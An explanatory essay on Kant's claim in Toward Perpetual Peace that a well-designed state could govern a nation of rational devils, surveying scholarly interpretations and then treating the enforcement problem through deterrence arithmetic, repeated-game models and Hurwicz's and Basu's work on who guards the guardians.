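# Kant's claim that a well-designed state could govern even a nation of intelligent devils

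## What did Kant claim about a nation of devils?

In one paragraph of his 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace* (*Zum ewigen Frieden*), Immanuel Kant imagines a nation of devils who are rational and selfish. They all need laws that bind everybody, but each would privately like to be exempt. Kant claims that the problem of setting up a state can be solved even for them, provided they have understanding. On this view, a state can make its members behave well even if they are not good.

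Scholars cite the passage as 8:366–367, its volume and page numbers in the Academy edition, the standard German edition of Kant's works.

### The essay of 1795

Kant published *Perpetual Peace* in 1795, the year the Peace of Basel ended the first stage of the wars that followed the French Revolution. Mary Campbell Smith, in the notes to her 1903 translation, names that settlement as the essay's immediate stimulus. Kant wrote the essay in the form of a treaty. Six preliminary articles forbid practices that perpetuate war, such as signing a peace with a secret reservation or interfering by force in another state's constitution. Three definitive articles set out what lasting peace requires: every state must have a republican constitution, free states must join in a federation, and foreigners must have a right to visit other countries without being treated with hostility.

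Kant discusses the nation of devils in the First Supplement, which follows the articles, where he asks what guarantees the treaty. His answer is nature, meaning the ordinary causes at work in human affairs, including selfish passions. He describes nature as an artist with a plan, but adds that people never observe such a plan and only supply it in thought. When he says that nature wills something, he means that it will happen whether people want it or not, rather than that anybody has a duty to do it. Reason commands people to live under law, at home and abroad. They mostly do not do so out of duty, but Kant argues that their selfish inclinations push them towards the same result.

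Kant applies the argument at three levels. Within a state, selfish people can check one another, and the nation of devils is his example of this. Between states, differences of language and religion stop any one power from absorbing the rest. Across borders, trade gives peoples an interest in peace. Kant writes that this guarantee is too weak to let anyone predict perpetual peace, but strong enough to show that the goal is not a fantasy and that people therefore have a duty to work for it.

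### Four terms

Kant wrote the devils paragraph for readers who knew his vocabulary, and four of his ideas need explaining first.

The *state of nature* is the condition of people who live side by side with no common authority over them. Kant calls it a state of war even when nobody is fighting, because the threat of fighting is constant. In a footnote, he argues that a neighbour in this condition harms me before he has done anything, since his lawlessness takes away my security, and that I may therefore require him to enter a common legal order with me or to move away from me. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, had also described life without government as war. But according to *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes argues for the state from the benefit to each party, while Kant argues from right, meaning the freedom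 of all under universal law. For Kant, people have a duty to leave the state of nature, whether or not they gain by it. The devils care nothing for duty, so only the argument from benefit applies to them.

A *republican constitution* is representative government under law in which one body makes the laws and another carries them out. Kant bases it on the members' freedom as human beings, their shared dependence on a single legislation, and their equality as citizens. Its opposite is despotism, where the same power makes and executes the laws. Whether a state is republican depends on how it governs, not on how many people rule. A monarchy can qualify if the monarch legislates in the name of the people's will and others execute the laws, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, though Kant thought an elected legislature was best. Democracy in Kant's sense does not qualify, because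 "all" both make decisions and execute them, even against the one person who disagrees.

Kant rejected the view that good rulers matter more than good forms of government. Titus and Marcus Aurelius ruled Rome as well as anyone ever has, he observes, but their successors were Domitian and Commodus. He argues that a good constitution would have kept these two from power, since their unfitness was plain from early on. Kant reasons the same way in the devils paragraph, where he judges a constitution by what it does when the people in it are bad.

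*Legality* is the conformity of conduct to law, whatever the motive. *Good will* is the disposition to do what is right because it is right. Kant's illustration, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is a shopkeeper who never overcharges an inexperienced customer because a reputation for honesty brings in trade. His conduct has legality but gives no evidence of good will. Kant divides his later *Metaphysics of Morals* in the same way. The doctrine of right deals with outer acts that affect other people and leaves motives aside, while the doctrine of virtue deals with acting from the proper motive. A state can enforce only the demands of right, since it can compel a man to pay his debts but not to pay them out of respect for duty.

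### From angels to devils

Kant begins by arguing that even a people with no internal quarrels would have to form a state, because it has neighbours and must be able to defend itself. This explains why states exist, but not why any of them should be republics. Kant admits that the republican constitution, the only one that fully fits the rights of human beings, is also the hardest to establish and even harder to preserve. Many people therefore say, he reports, that it would take a state of angels, because human beings are too selfish for anything so sublime. Campbell Smith pairs this with a remark from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Social Contract* that a nation of gods could govern itself as a democracy, but that so perfect a government does not suit men.

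The objection threatens the whole essay. If only angels can sustain a republic, the first definitive article requires something impossible, and a federation of republics is impossible too.

Kant grants the objectors that people are selfish but denies that this matters. The state must instead be organised well, which he thinks is within human power. The organisation is good when "the state directs the forces within it against each other" so that each hinders or cancels the other's destructive effect. From the standpoint of reason, the outcome is the same as if neither force existed. A man in such a state is "forced to be a good citizen" even if he is not a morally good person. Kant says little here about how this could work in practice.

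Earlier in the essay, Kant gives an example of how a constitution can make selfishness useful. Citizens whose consent is needed for a war will think hard before agreeing to it, since they would have to fight, pay for it out of their own property and carry the debt afterwards. A ruler who treats the state as his property loses none of his feasts and hunts by declaring war, so he declares it lightly. The citizens need not be any kinder than the ruler, because the constitution leaves the decision to the people who would bear the burdens of war.

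Kant takes his reply to its extreme with the example of devils. If selfishness is no obstacle to a good state, the problem of designing one should still have a solution when he takes away whatever goodness human beings have. His readers dispute exactly what kind of beings he had in mind. A state that works for devils should also work for a better population, but only if its people are at least as clear about their interests as the devils are, and Kant gives reason to doubt that. A few pages earlier, he remarks that men go to war from love of glory, without any selfish motive, and sometimes only to display their courage. Such people are not angels, and a constitution that relies on everyone's prudence may handle them worse than it handles devils.

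### The German sentence

Kant wrote that the problem of founding a state (*das Problem der Staatserrichtung*) is soluble "selbst für ein Volk von Teufeln (wenn sie nur Verstand haben)". A modern translation that prints the Academy page numbers renders this as "a nation of devils (if only they possess understanding)". Campbell Smith has "race of devils, granted that they have intelligence". Jonathan Bennett's free modern rendering of *Toward Perpetual Peace* (2010) also uses "race", but translates the condition as "as long as they can think".

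"Nation" is a better translation of *Volk* than "race," which suggests a species. Kant describes a constitution as the act of general will by which a crowd becomes a people, and the devils have to become a people in that political sense.

*Verstand* is harder to translate. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* it is a technical term for the faculty that brings experience under concepts, which Kant distinguishes from reason (*Vernunft*). The devils paragraph does not seem to need this technical sense. *Verstand haben* is also everyday German for having one's wits about one, which Bennett's version captures well. To a reader today, "intelligence" suggests a scale on which the devils might stand higher or lower, but Kant asks only that they have the capacity. A devil only has to see that he needs common laws and recognize what serves his own ends when other devils stand in his way.

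### The problem and its four conditions

Kant states the problem itself in quotation marks, like an exercise set for a student. Four conditions make it up.

1. The members are rational beings. They can grasp a law and act with an eye to consequences.
2. As a group, they need universal laws for their preservation. Beings who could each survive alone would have no reason to put up with a state.
3. Each of them is secretly inclined to make an exception of himself. He wants the laws to hold, for everybody else.
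4. Their constitution must make their private intentions check one another, so that their public conduct is just as if they had no such intentions.

The problem is difficult because the second and third conditions are in tension. Kant's devil supports the laws but cheats, and he gains from cheating only while the others comply, so he has to keep his inclination secret. He also cannot openly propose a statute that exempts him, because under the equality that Kant builds into a republic, nobody can place another person under a legal obligation without submitting to a law that could bind him in the same way. In the second appendix to the essay, Kant makes secrecy a test of injustice, which the devil's private exemption fails. An action wrongs other people if announcing its principle would defeat its purpose by rousing everyone against it.

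The fourth condition defines success by legality alone. Kant requires only that the devils' evil intentions have no effect on their public conduct; those intentions need not weaken. The standard is demanding, since the devils must behave in public as people with no wish to cheat would, but nobody has to inspect their motives.

Kant does not say who organises the devils, because he writes the statement in infinitives, "to organize them and arrange a constitution for them". Campbell Smith translates this as "how are we to order their affairs", which puts a human legislator outside the population, while Bennett gives a bare command to establish a constitution. The omission matters because it leaves open whether the devils can found their own state or can only live in one that somebody else has designed. A few lines later Kant says that people with hostile intentions can be brought to compel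 each other to submit to coercive laws, which suggests that the devils would at least enforce the laws themselves.

### Why Kant thought the problem soluble

"It must be possible to solve such a problem", Kant writes, because the solution requires knowing only how to use the mechanism of nature on human beings so that their conflicting intentions bring them under law, not how to make them morally better. As evidence, he points to existing states. They are badly organised, but their outward conduct already comes close to what the idea of right prescribes, although inner morality "is certainly not the cause".

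Neither argument settles the matter. A task may require only technical knowledge that nobody can obtain, and in the first appendix Kant himself says that attempts to engineer peace from a knowledge of human nature have uncertain results. The evidence from actual states is better, but it comes from human populations, in which some people presumably keep the law because they think it right. Kant asserts that their morality does not produce the order, but he does not show this. It is also hard to test against existing states, since nobody has observed one whose citizens lacked good will. The paragraph does establish the more limited but still important point that selfishness among citizens does not by itself prove that a republic is impossible.

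Kant adds that the good moral education of a people follows from a good constitution, and that one should not expect the constitution to grow out of the people's morality. This reverses the order the objectors assume, in which citizens would have to become angels before they could have a republic.

Kant explains in a footnote to the first appendix how the improvement might come about. In Campbell Smith's translation, every citizen believes that he would hold the idea of right sacred if he could expect everyone else to do the same. In the state of nature he has no such assurance, so he has a standing excuse not to. A government strong enough to restrain violence provides part of the assurance and removes part of the excuse. It gives the whole society an appearance of morality and makes it easier for real respect for law to develop beneath that appearance. Kant calls this a great advance towards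 doing one's duty for its own sake, though not yet a moral step. He is speaking of human beings, who in his view have a moral disposition to develop. He does not predict this for the devils, and the problem he sets for them must be solved without changing their intentions.

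## Who are the devils, and did Kant think good will could be dispensed with?

Kant left open who organises the devils, and he said little about what they are like. Scholars disagree about both, and how much the passage proves depends on the answers. If devils can found and run a state, politics can do without good will altogether, but if they can only live in a state that better people founded and run, Kant has shown much less. His other political writings support the weaker claim, because he asks for good will in rulers but never says that subjects need it in order to obey.

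### A state for devils or by devils

The German philosopher Otfried Höffe gives the simplest description of the devils in a 1992 essay. In *Evil, yet righteous*, Bark (2025) quotes his description of a being guided by prudence alone in dealing with others of his kind. Höffe's devil cooperates when both sides gain, and otherwise lies and cheats without hesitation. This fits Kant's paragraph well, since the devils there want common laws but secretly cheat. It also suggests that devils could set up a state by themselves, since each of them gains from having one. In a companion paper, *Would devils be devils with theoretical reason alone under a Kantian account?* (2025), Bark calls this the standard interpretation.

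William Clohesy rejected this view in 1995, stressing that Kant says the problem is soluble *for* a nation of devils (*für*), not *by* one. He also takes *Verstand* in its technical sense, so that his devils have only theoretical reason. They can work out causes and effects, including what a law would do for them, but they have no grasp of what anyone ought to do. In Bark's account of this reading, such devils are neither able nor willing to make a constitution. A "wise and extraordinarily patient lawgiver" from outside makes one for them on moral principles, and they obey because they calculate that no other system would suit them better. Clohesy wanted to rule out the idea that calculation alone could be the source of political institutions, which Kant would never have accepted.

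Bark objects that Kant says the solution requires understanding, but does not say that the devils have nothing else. A musician needs technical skill to perform a piece, but his reason is not limited to that skill. Bark's main objection is that Clohesy's devils could not be evil. According to Kant, impulses determine what an animal does, while a human being acts on an impulse only by making it his reason for acting. Because he chooses his ends in this way, he is the author of his actions, and others can hold him accountable for them. Clohesy's devil receives his ends from nature and calculates only the means. Kant remarks in the *Groundwork* that a doctor and a poisoner may need the same technical knowledge. A being with only that knowledge could not see a moral difference between curing and killing.

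Bark is probably right about Kant's meaning. Kant says the devils have evil intentions and make exceptions of themselves, which is how the *Groundwork* describes people who recognise the moral law while breaking it. Clohesy himself calls the devils capable of moral thought, which a purely theoretical being would not be. But the objection hardly affects whether the state would work, because a penalty changes the calculation of a merely calculating being whether or not anyone can blame it. Bark adds that such devils would break the law if they saw the slightest chance of escaping punishment, but that is a problem for any nation of devils.

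Bark's devils fully understand morality but always put self-interest first. He derives their character from Kant's conditions. They need laws for their preservation, so they must be vulnerable to one another. They also have evil intentions, which Bark takes to mean that each would subdue, enslave or kill the rest if he gained by it. He thinks Höffe makes them too cooperative. Left alone, they would sink into what Kant's *Anthropology* calls barbarism, which is force without law or freedom. Coercive law has to redirect them by penalizing violence, so that each devil's selfishness gives him a reason to refrain from it and he behaves as a good person would.

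Bark argues that Kant is asking how to order the relations of intelligent devils, and that the state is part of the answer. On this reading, the devils do not have to found the state. Kant assumes a republic with coercive laws and claims that even devils would act rightly under it.

The German text is hard to reconcile with Bark's reading here, since Kant calls the soluble problem "the problem of founding a state" in the same sentence that introduces the devils. A rational devil who preferred barbarism would also seem to misjudge his own interest, because a stronger devil could kill him at any time. Still, Bark has noticed a difficulty missing from the standard interpretation, which is that a devil can see that everyone needs a state and still leave the work and danger of building it to others.

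### The "diabolical being" of the *Religion*

None of these devils loves evil for its own sake. Kant considers that possibility in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) and denies that a human being could be a "diabolical being". Formosa shows in *Kant on the Limits of Human Evil* that Kant does not always mean the same thing by a devil. The diabolical being of the *Religion* has a reason so corrupt that resistance to the moral law is itself a motive, which Kant considers a contradiction in a free agent. Formosa explains that the faculty that lets an agent choose means to its ends also presents it with the moral law, so an agent that lost the moral law would also lose its capacity to choose. In his lectures on ethics, Kant uses the devil as an imaginary extreme, a being opposite to an angel that does only evil, without inner struggle.

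Formosa calls the devils of *Perpetual Peace* rational amoralists. They can recognise which principles are fit to be laws for everybody, but this does little to motivate them, and they want to know how they would benefit. Formosa finds it easy to imagine an entire nation of such people. Kant's view of human evil allows for them, since he thinks people become evil by putting self-love before morality, and the devils always do this.

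Kant's solution works only for devils of this selfish kind. A legal system controls a selfish being by threatening to take away something he values if he commits a crime. A being devoted to evil for its own sake would not care about his own happiness, so neither fines and prison nor other devils' threats to his property would deter him.

### Motives for obeying and the source of authority

Most scholars reject the inference that, because selfish calculation can sustain a state of devils, it also gives the state its authority. Bark reports that Wolfgang Kersting calls this idea "prudence in the service of self-interest" and denies that Kant held it. Bark also quotes three other scholars who make similar points. Allen Wood takes Kant to mean that reason requires a society in which external coercion would be enough to protect rights, even among beings with no moral virtue. Bernd Ludwig says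 that people can obey the law from any "motivating mechanism". Katrin Flikschuh confines the point about self-interest to the enforcement of law and denies that it has any bearing on what makes law just.

A taxpayer who pays only because he fears an audit would lose his motive for paying if the auditors went on strike, but he would still owe the money. In the same way, the devils' fear of punishment explains why they comply with the law, but not why it binds them.

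Bark accepts this view but thinks it does not go far enough. For Kant, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, whatever its motive. He even says that other people can be free although I would like in my heart to infringe their freedom, as long as I do not act on the wish. Bark concludes that a devil who obeys just laws out of fear is fully righteous, though he lacks virtue, because being righteous does not require virtue. This conclusion depends on the laws being just, since a devil who obeyed a despot's unjust decrees would be law-abiding but not righteous.

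Kant rejects prudence as the foundation of law. Guyer (2025) argues in *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* that the authority of law must therefore come from morality, because Kant recognises only two kinds of practical reason, morality and prudent self-love. A law founded on prudence alone would bind each person only when keeping it suited him. Some scholars who separate Kant's theory of law from his moral theory cite the devils as evidence for their view. Guyer replies that purely selfish agents could work out what the laws of a state should be, but would set up and maintain the state only when each of them thought it in his own interest, and nobody could rely on their always thinking so.

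The common view explains how Kant could describe a state of devils without becoming a follower of Hobbes. But neither that view nor Wood's statement of what reason requires shows whether fear and advantage would actually hold such a state together.

### Why good people need a state

The objectors in *Perpetual Peace* think a republic would suit only angels. In the Doctrine of Right, the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argues that even angels would need a state. People must leave the state of nature "no matter how good and right-loving" they might be (6:312).

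Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, explains why good intentions are not enough. Suppose that a settler encloses an empty field. This puts everyone else under a new duty to keep out, though none of them agreed to it and no private person has the authority to impose it. His neighbours also have no assurance that he will respect their fields, so they have no enforceable obligation to respect his. If they disagree with him about the boundary, neither side has to accept the other's judgment, however honest both are. A legislature, an executive and a court solve these three problems because they act in everybody's name.

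Other scholars agree that Kant's argument does not depend on human wickedness. Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, notes that Kant thought people were prone to violate one another's freedom, but that he bases the need for law on the mere possibility that they could. Baxley (2017), in *Why Even Kantian Angels Need the State*, defends the same point against Robert Hanna, who reads Kant as an anarchist at heart. Hanna argues that Kant's political theory assumes people are selfish, while his ethics assumes they can act from duty. Baxley answers that even perfectly virtuous agents would have no guarantee of their freedom, because each would depend on the continuing good will of the others. She thinks only an enforceable right provides that guarantee.

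The state has to make law on everyone's behalf and judge disputes impartially, as well as restrain bad people. If restraint were its only purpose, devils would be the hardest possible case, and a state that could manage them could manage anyone. But a devil who stays out of his neighbour's field for fear of a fine shows only that enforcement can work without good will, not that a devil could judge impartially where the field ends.

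### The master who needs a master

Kant had addressed the problem of selfish officials eleven years before *Perpetual Peace*, in "Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim" (1784). In its fifth proposition, he compares citizens to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each has to reach past the others for light, while trees that stand alone grow crooked. A just constitution likewise brings order to people who would misuse their freedom if unconstrained.

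The sixth proposition describes those people almost exactly as Kant later describes the devils. As a rational creature, man wishes for a law that limits everyone's freedom, but his selfish inclination leads him to exempt himself where he can. Kant uses the same German verb for this, *ausnehmen*, in both places. In 1784, however, he concludes that man is an animal who needs a master to break his will and force him to obey. The master can only come from the human race, so he is also an animal who needs a master. Replacing one ruler with a group does not help, because each member would abuse his freedom if he had nobody above him. The highest authority would have to be just in itself and yet human.

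Kant calls this the hardest problem and the last that humanity will solve. He says a perfect solution is impossible because nobody can build anything entirely straight from the crooked wood that human beings are made of. People can only approach one, and to do so they need a correct idea of a possible constitution, long experience of the world and, above all, a good will ready to accept the constitution. Guyer treats all three as necessary. The chain of enforcement has to end with someone who has nobody to fear, and Guyer concludes that only respect for the moral law can restrain that person.

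Kant probably had not given up on good will in rulers by 1795, since he asks for it again a few pages after the devils paragraph. One reason to suspect a change of mind is that in the earlier essay he looks for a person or body fit to hold final authority, while in the devils paragraph he relies on selfish forces that cancel one another, which might make a just master unnecessary. His theory of peace did change in other ways. Kleingeld reports that Kant appealed to the enlightened self-interest of rulers in the 1780s and relied on a much broader set of natural forces in the 1790s, including the peaceful tendencies of republics.

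### The moral politician and the publicity test

In the first appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant contrasts two kinds of statesman. The *political moralist* tailors his morality to his own advantage. The *moral politician* follows prudence only as far as it is compatible with morality. When he finds a defect in the constitution, he considers it his duty to work to correct it as soon as possible, even if his own interests suffer (8:372). Kant says that the political moralist treats the design of a state as a merely technical task, while the moral politician treats it as a moral one. This fits poorly with the devils paragraph, where Kant presents the problem as technical and says that it must be soluble.

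Guyer argues that Kant has to ask this much of rulers because he allows nobody else to replace a bad constitution. Kant denies that subjects have a right to rebel, because rebellion returns everyone to lawlessness, at least for a time. They may criticise the government in print, and Kant calls this freedom of the pen the only safeguard of the people's rights, but only the ruler can act on the criticism. A political moralist will do so only if he thinks it serves him. Guyer's examples are Louis XVI and Charles I, who both thought they could keep their crowns, Louis by making small concessions and Charles by refusing to make any.

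Unlike Kant's ideal subjects, devils would rebel whenever they stood to gain from it, even though Kant denies that subjects have a right to rebel. A selfish ruler would know this and so have a reason to make concessions. Conscientious subjects would not give him that reason. But he would have an equally good reason to spend his revenue on guards and informers, so the threat of revolt does not reliably lead to a republic.

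Devils could also apply Kant's publicity test without caring about justice. The test, which appears in the second appendix, rules out plans that would fail if announced. Kant argues that rebels fail this test. If a people announced when founding a state that it would overthrow the ruler in certain cases, it would be claiming lawful power over him, and he would not be the head of state. The ruler, however, can announce that he will punish rebels with death.

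A devil might keep to plans he could make public simply because he expects others to resist the rest. But this motive restrains only those who have reason to fear resistance. Kant admits that a principle is not just merely because it can be made public, since someone with decisively superior power has no need to conceal his aims. An official who takes bribes would therefore fail this publicity test, because his scheme depends on secrecy, but a ruler strong enough to plunder his subjects openly could pass it.

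### Subjects, founders and officials

The case that devils could have a state is strongest when they are its subjects. Kant holds throughout that right concerns outward conduct and that coercion can secure it, and none of the readings above denies that selfish people can keep just laws under a working government. Even Guyer, who insists most firmly that politics needs morality, accepts that a properly run state can make people act justly when their own motives would not, though he allows for some crime even in the best-run state.

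Guyer thinks that devils could solve the problem of founding a state intellectually but could not will the state into existence. Kant's account of history is more favourable to them. As Kleingeld explains, Kant believed that Louis XVI gave France the chance to become a republic because the king had run out of money and had to turn to the people for help. On that account, the king did not need a good will. Kant also writes in the first appendix that a state has to begin with force, and that one can hardly expect whoever unites a people by force to let them choose a rightful constitution afterwards. So devils might get a republic through a despot's miscalculation, but nothing in Kant's account shows that they could create one on purpose.

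Devils as officials are the hardest to reconcile with the rest of Kant's work. A nation made up entirely of devils must appoint devils as its judges, ministers and police. Clohesy avoids this difficulty by bringing in a lawgiver from outside, but Kant says in 1784 that human beings have no master outside their own species. A state under such a lawgiver also would not show what a nation of devils can do by itself. Bark assumes coercive laws without explaining why devils would enforce them honestly. Kant's remark that a good state directs its forces against each other might apply to officials as well as citizens, with each office keeping watch on the rest. He does not work this out, and both the sixth proposition and his portrait of the moral politician suggest that he did not expect such checks to be enough. He successfully defends the claim that a state can govern devils, provided that the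 people who run the state are not all devils themselves.

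## How can rules hold among agents who would each break them if they could?

Kant said that a good state sets its members' selfish forces against each other, but he left the details to others. Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a philosopher who built on Kant's work, supplied some within two years, and economists have since added more. Penalties can give selfish agents a reason to avoid crime, and the prospect of future dealings can give them a reason to be honest even without police. Neither explains why selfish officials would do their jobs. This is the hardest part of the problem, because penalties deter crime only if someone is willing to impose them.

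### Penalties

A selfish agent breaks a rule when he expects to gain by it. Suppose that he gains *g* from the offence, that the authorities catch him with probability *p*, and that he then loses *F*. He complies when

*p* × *F* > *g*.

A devil who could steal 100 coins, with a one in four chance of getting caught, will leave them alone only if he would lose more than 400 coins if caught, including the 100 he has to hand back.

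Economists apply the same reasoning to business. In his lecture *The Republic of Beliefs*, Basu (2018) describes an entrepreneur who opens a coal mine if the expected revenue exceeds the cost. A law against mining adds an expected fine to his costs. Basu calls this the traditional approach to law.

Raising *F* costs less than hiring more police, but it has three drawbacks. First, a devil can lose only what he has. If he owns 300 coins and fines are the only penalty, no fine will stop the theft in the example. Second, harsh penalties for small crimes remove the reason to stop at small crimes. A thief who already faces death for stealing a loaf loses nothing more by killing the witness. Third, the larger the fine, the more an offender will pay the officer who catches him. A devil who faces a loss of 400 is better off paying any bribe below 400.

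Fichte went further than the deterrence condition. In *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796–97; titled *The Science of Rights* in an older English translation), he argued that coercive law should make every wrong defeat its own purpose. Clarke (2009) explains in *Fichte and Hegel on Recognition* that Fichte had earlier derived natural rights from the moral law, but gave this up after reading Kant's essay of 1784 and *Perpetual Peace*. He now held that a state must be able to enforce the law even if nobody has a good will. Clarke adds that Fichte assumed only that anyone might be selfish, not that everyone was.

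That assumption is enough to destroy trust, even between honest neighbours, and promises cannot restore it because neither can tell whether the other means what he says. Fichte also rejected physical restraint as a general solution. He argued that people can overcome mechanical obstacles, and that a state that handled them like machines would destroy the freedom that law exists to protect. The law therefore has to act on what people want.

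Fichte's solution was an arrangement in which pursuing an unlawful end always brings about its opposite. A thief steals to become richer, so if theft reliably makes him poorer, his own greed gives him a reason not to steal. Fichte wrote that the unlawful will would then annihilate itself, and that outward conduct would no longer require good will. The law would not constrain a person who had no wish to steal.

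Fichte treated carelessness separately, because a careless person has no unlawful aim for the law to frustrate. He proposed that whatever you lose through my negligence, I should lose as well. I would then look after your property as carefully as my own, even if I cared only about mine.

Fichte wanted all this to work with "mechanical necessity", which in the deterrence condition means that *p* equals 1. Any penalty larger than the gain is then enough. When punishment is uncertain, his rule that an offender should suffer the same wrong he inflicted is too lenient. Suppose the thief, when caught, returns the 100 coins and forfeits another 100. If the police catch him one time in four, he gains 100 coins on each of three thefts and loses 100 on the fourth, for an average gain of 50 coins per theft.

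### Repeated dealings

Two devils may have reason to behave honestly even if no police officer is watching. Game theorists study such cases with the *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story in which the police question two prisoners separately and each gets a lighter sentence if he informs on the other.

Imagine two devils with neighbouring fields. Each season, each devil either respects the boundary or steals from the other's crop at night. The table gives the first devil's payoffs; the second devil's are the same with the roles reversed.

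| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **He cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **He cheats** | 5 | 1 |

Without a state, Kant's devils are in the position of two players who meet only once and can each cooperate or cheat. A player who cheats gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had cooperated.

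Now suppose that they farm side by side for an indefinite time. Let *δ* be the weight that a devil puts on the next season compared with the present one. It combines his patience with the chance that there will be a next season. A payoff of 3 next season is worth 3*δ* to him now, and a payoff of 3 in the season after that is worth 3*δ*². Suppose also that each devil cooperates until he sees the other cheat, and then cheats for good. If cheating is always visible, a devil compares two totals:

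- Cooperating for ever: 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*)
- Cheating now: 5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Cooperating yields a devil at least as much as stealing when 3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 0.5. A devil who values next season at least half as much as this one therefore has no selfish reason to steal.

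The victim does not need a sense of justice to carry out the threat, because once he expects his neighbour to cheat every season, he gets 1 by cheating back and 0 by cooperating. But after a theft, both devils would do better to forgive and start again, since each would get 3 a season instead of 1. If the thief expects that offer, he has less to fear from stealing. The arrangement would also fail if the devils knew which season was the last. Neither would have a reason to cooperate in that season, so neither could lose anything by cheating in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

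Real cheats hide what they do. Suppose that the victim notices a theft only with probability *q* and otherwise blames the missing crop on birds. Let *δ* be 0.9. A devil who always cooperates gets 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Once his neighbour has noticed a theft, his future is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from the following season on. If he steals once and then goes back to cooperating, he can expect

5 + 0.9 × [10*q* + 30(1 − *q*)] = 32 − 18*q*.

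Honesty is better when 30 > 32 − 18*q*, or *q* > 1/9. The same threshold applies to a devil who plans to steal every season until his neighbour notices. If *V* is the value of his plan, then *V* = 5 + 0.9 × [10*q* + (1 − *q*)*V*], so *V* = (5 + 9*q*)/(0.1 + 0.9*q*), which is less than 30 only if *q* > 1/9. He steals if his neighbour notices one theft in twenty, because the plan is then worth about 37.6, but not if his neighbour notices one in five, which lowers its value to about 24.3.

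Stealing once brings an extra 2 now. If the neighbour notices, which happens with probability *q*, the thief loses 2 a season for the rest of the relationship, a loss equivalent to 18 today. He therefore stays honest if *q* × 18 > 2. This is the deterrence condition again, but here the penalty is the loss of a profitable relationship, and the victim imposes it himself.

Two devils who expect to deal with each other again could keep a bargain, but rules are harder to maintain across a nation. Strangers may never meet again, and a thief who takes a little from everyone gives no single victim much reason to investigate. Devils therefore have good reason to want courts and police, who can keep records and punish a cheat on behalf of people he will never see again. But the judges and police would also be devils, so they too would break the rules if they could.

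### Who makes the enforcers enforce?

Fichte saw the difficulty with his principle as soon as he stated it. If two people agree to punish whichever of them wrongs the other, the wrongdoer will not help to punish himself, and the victim may take more than he is owed. The agreement would work only if each person had exactly as much power as he had right, and Fichte thought this was possible only in a state.

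Even an agreement to protect each other is unreliable. If I promise to defend you on condition that you defend me, each of us can say, when the time comes, that the other has not yet done his part. Fichte's answer was to have everyone pay taxes in advance for a common force, so that each person keeps his side of the bargain by joining the state. Because nobody knows who will be attacked, everyone can see the force as protection for himself. This helps with free riders, but only if someone collects the taxes and spends them on defence.

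In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) explained why well-designed incentives are not enough. He rejected some game theorists' conclusion that rules enforce themselves if they produce a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing his own choice alone. Calculations of such equilibria usually cover only the moves that the rules permit. A voter may have no better legal choice than to vote for his favourite candidate, and still do better by stuffing the ballot box. Hurwicz therefore studied what he called the *true game*, which includes every move a player could actually make and its real consequences. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones in that game.

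For Kant's devils, a rule is self-enforcing only if each party, officials included, does best by keeping it as long as the others keep it, even when his options include theft, bribery and murder.

Hurwicz took his title from the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that a husband gains nothing by putting his wife under guard, because he cannot trust the guards. A second guard posted to watch the first would need watching too. Kant described the same regress in 1784, when he wrote that man needs a master who himself needs a master. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

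Hurwicz thought that the regress could end in several ways. One is through devices that need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Another is through honest people with enough power or standing to make lower officials behave. Hurwicz called these people *intervenors*, and thought that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. A nation of devils has no intervenors, so it cannot end the regress in this second way.

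Elections do not depend on honest people in the same way. If the police are corrupt and their elected supervisors tolerate it, citizens who suffer from the corruption can vote the supervisors out. This gives the supervisors a selfish reason to discipline the police. The supervisors guard the police, the police guard the citizens, and the citizens guard the supervisors, which forms a circle. Hurwicz also described a circle of three guards, each watching the next. Ambition can also give officials a reason to act against corruption. In one of his examples, officials in an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting and had them arrested. The arrests advanced the careers of the officials behind the sting and protected them from blame.

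These examples show that the regress need not be infinite, but they rely on important assumptions. Hurwicz's circle of guards works if watching a guard is enough to keep him honest, but three devils might agree to split the treasure. The ambitious officials needed superiors who rewarded convictions more generously than criminals rewarded silence. A selfish voter has little reason to study his supervisors' records, because his vote will hardly ever decide an election and he can free-ride on voters who do study them. Hurwicz did not claim that self-interest always keeps officials honest. He gave Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as an example of failure, and concluded that whether a society can implement a rule depends partly on what its members want.

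### Law as a shared expectation

The traditional approach to law assumes that if a statute sets a fine, someone will collect it. In *The Republic of Beliefs*, Basu drops this assumption and treats politicians, judges and bureaucrats as self-interested players in the same game as the citizens. His lecture gives the example of India's public food distribution system, where about 54 per cent of the grain went astray in 2004–05 and about 44 per cent three years later. The rules failed to prevent this because the people who handled the grain had their own interests.

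Open's *Corruption Conundrum*, an article about Basu's ideas, applies the point to an Indian anti-corruption law, the Lokpal Act. An official who could take bribes before the act can still take them afterwards. Anyone who expects the act to stop him assumes that the police and investigators are saints. This resembles the objection Kant set out to answer, that a republic would have to be a state of angels.

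A law can still change behaviour if it changes what people expect of one another. *Do people know Kaushik Basu's theory of law as focal point?*, a mailing-list post, includes a comment by the economist Herbert Gintis on an earlier book by Basu. Gintis uses the example of a speed limit. A motorist slows down because a police officer might fine him. The officer issues fines because his captain would otherwise punish him, and the captain fears someone else in turn. Nobody in the chain has to care about road safety, because each acts on what he expects the next person to do.

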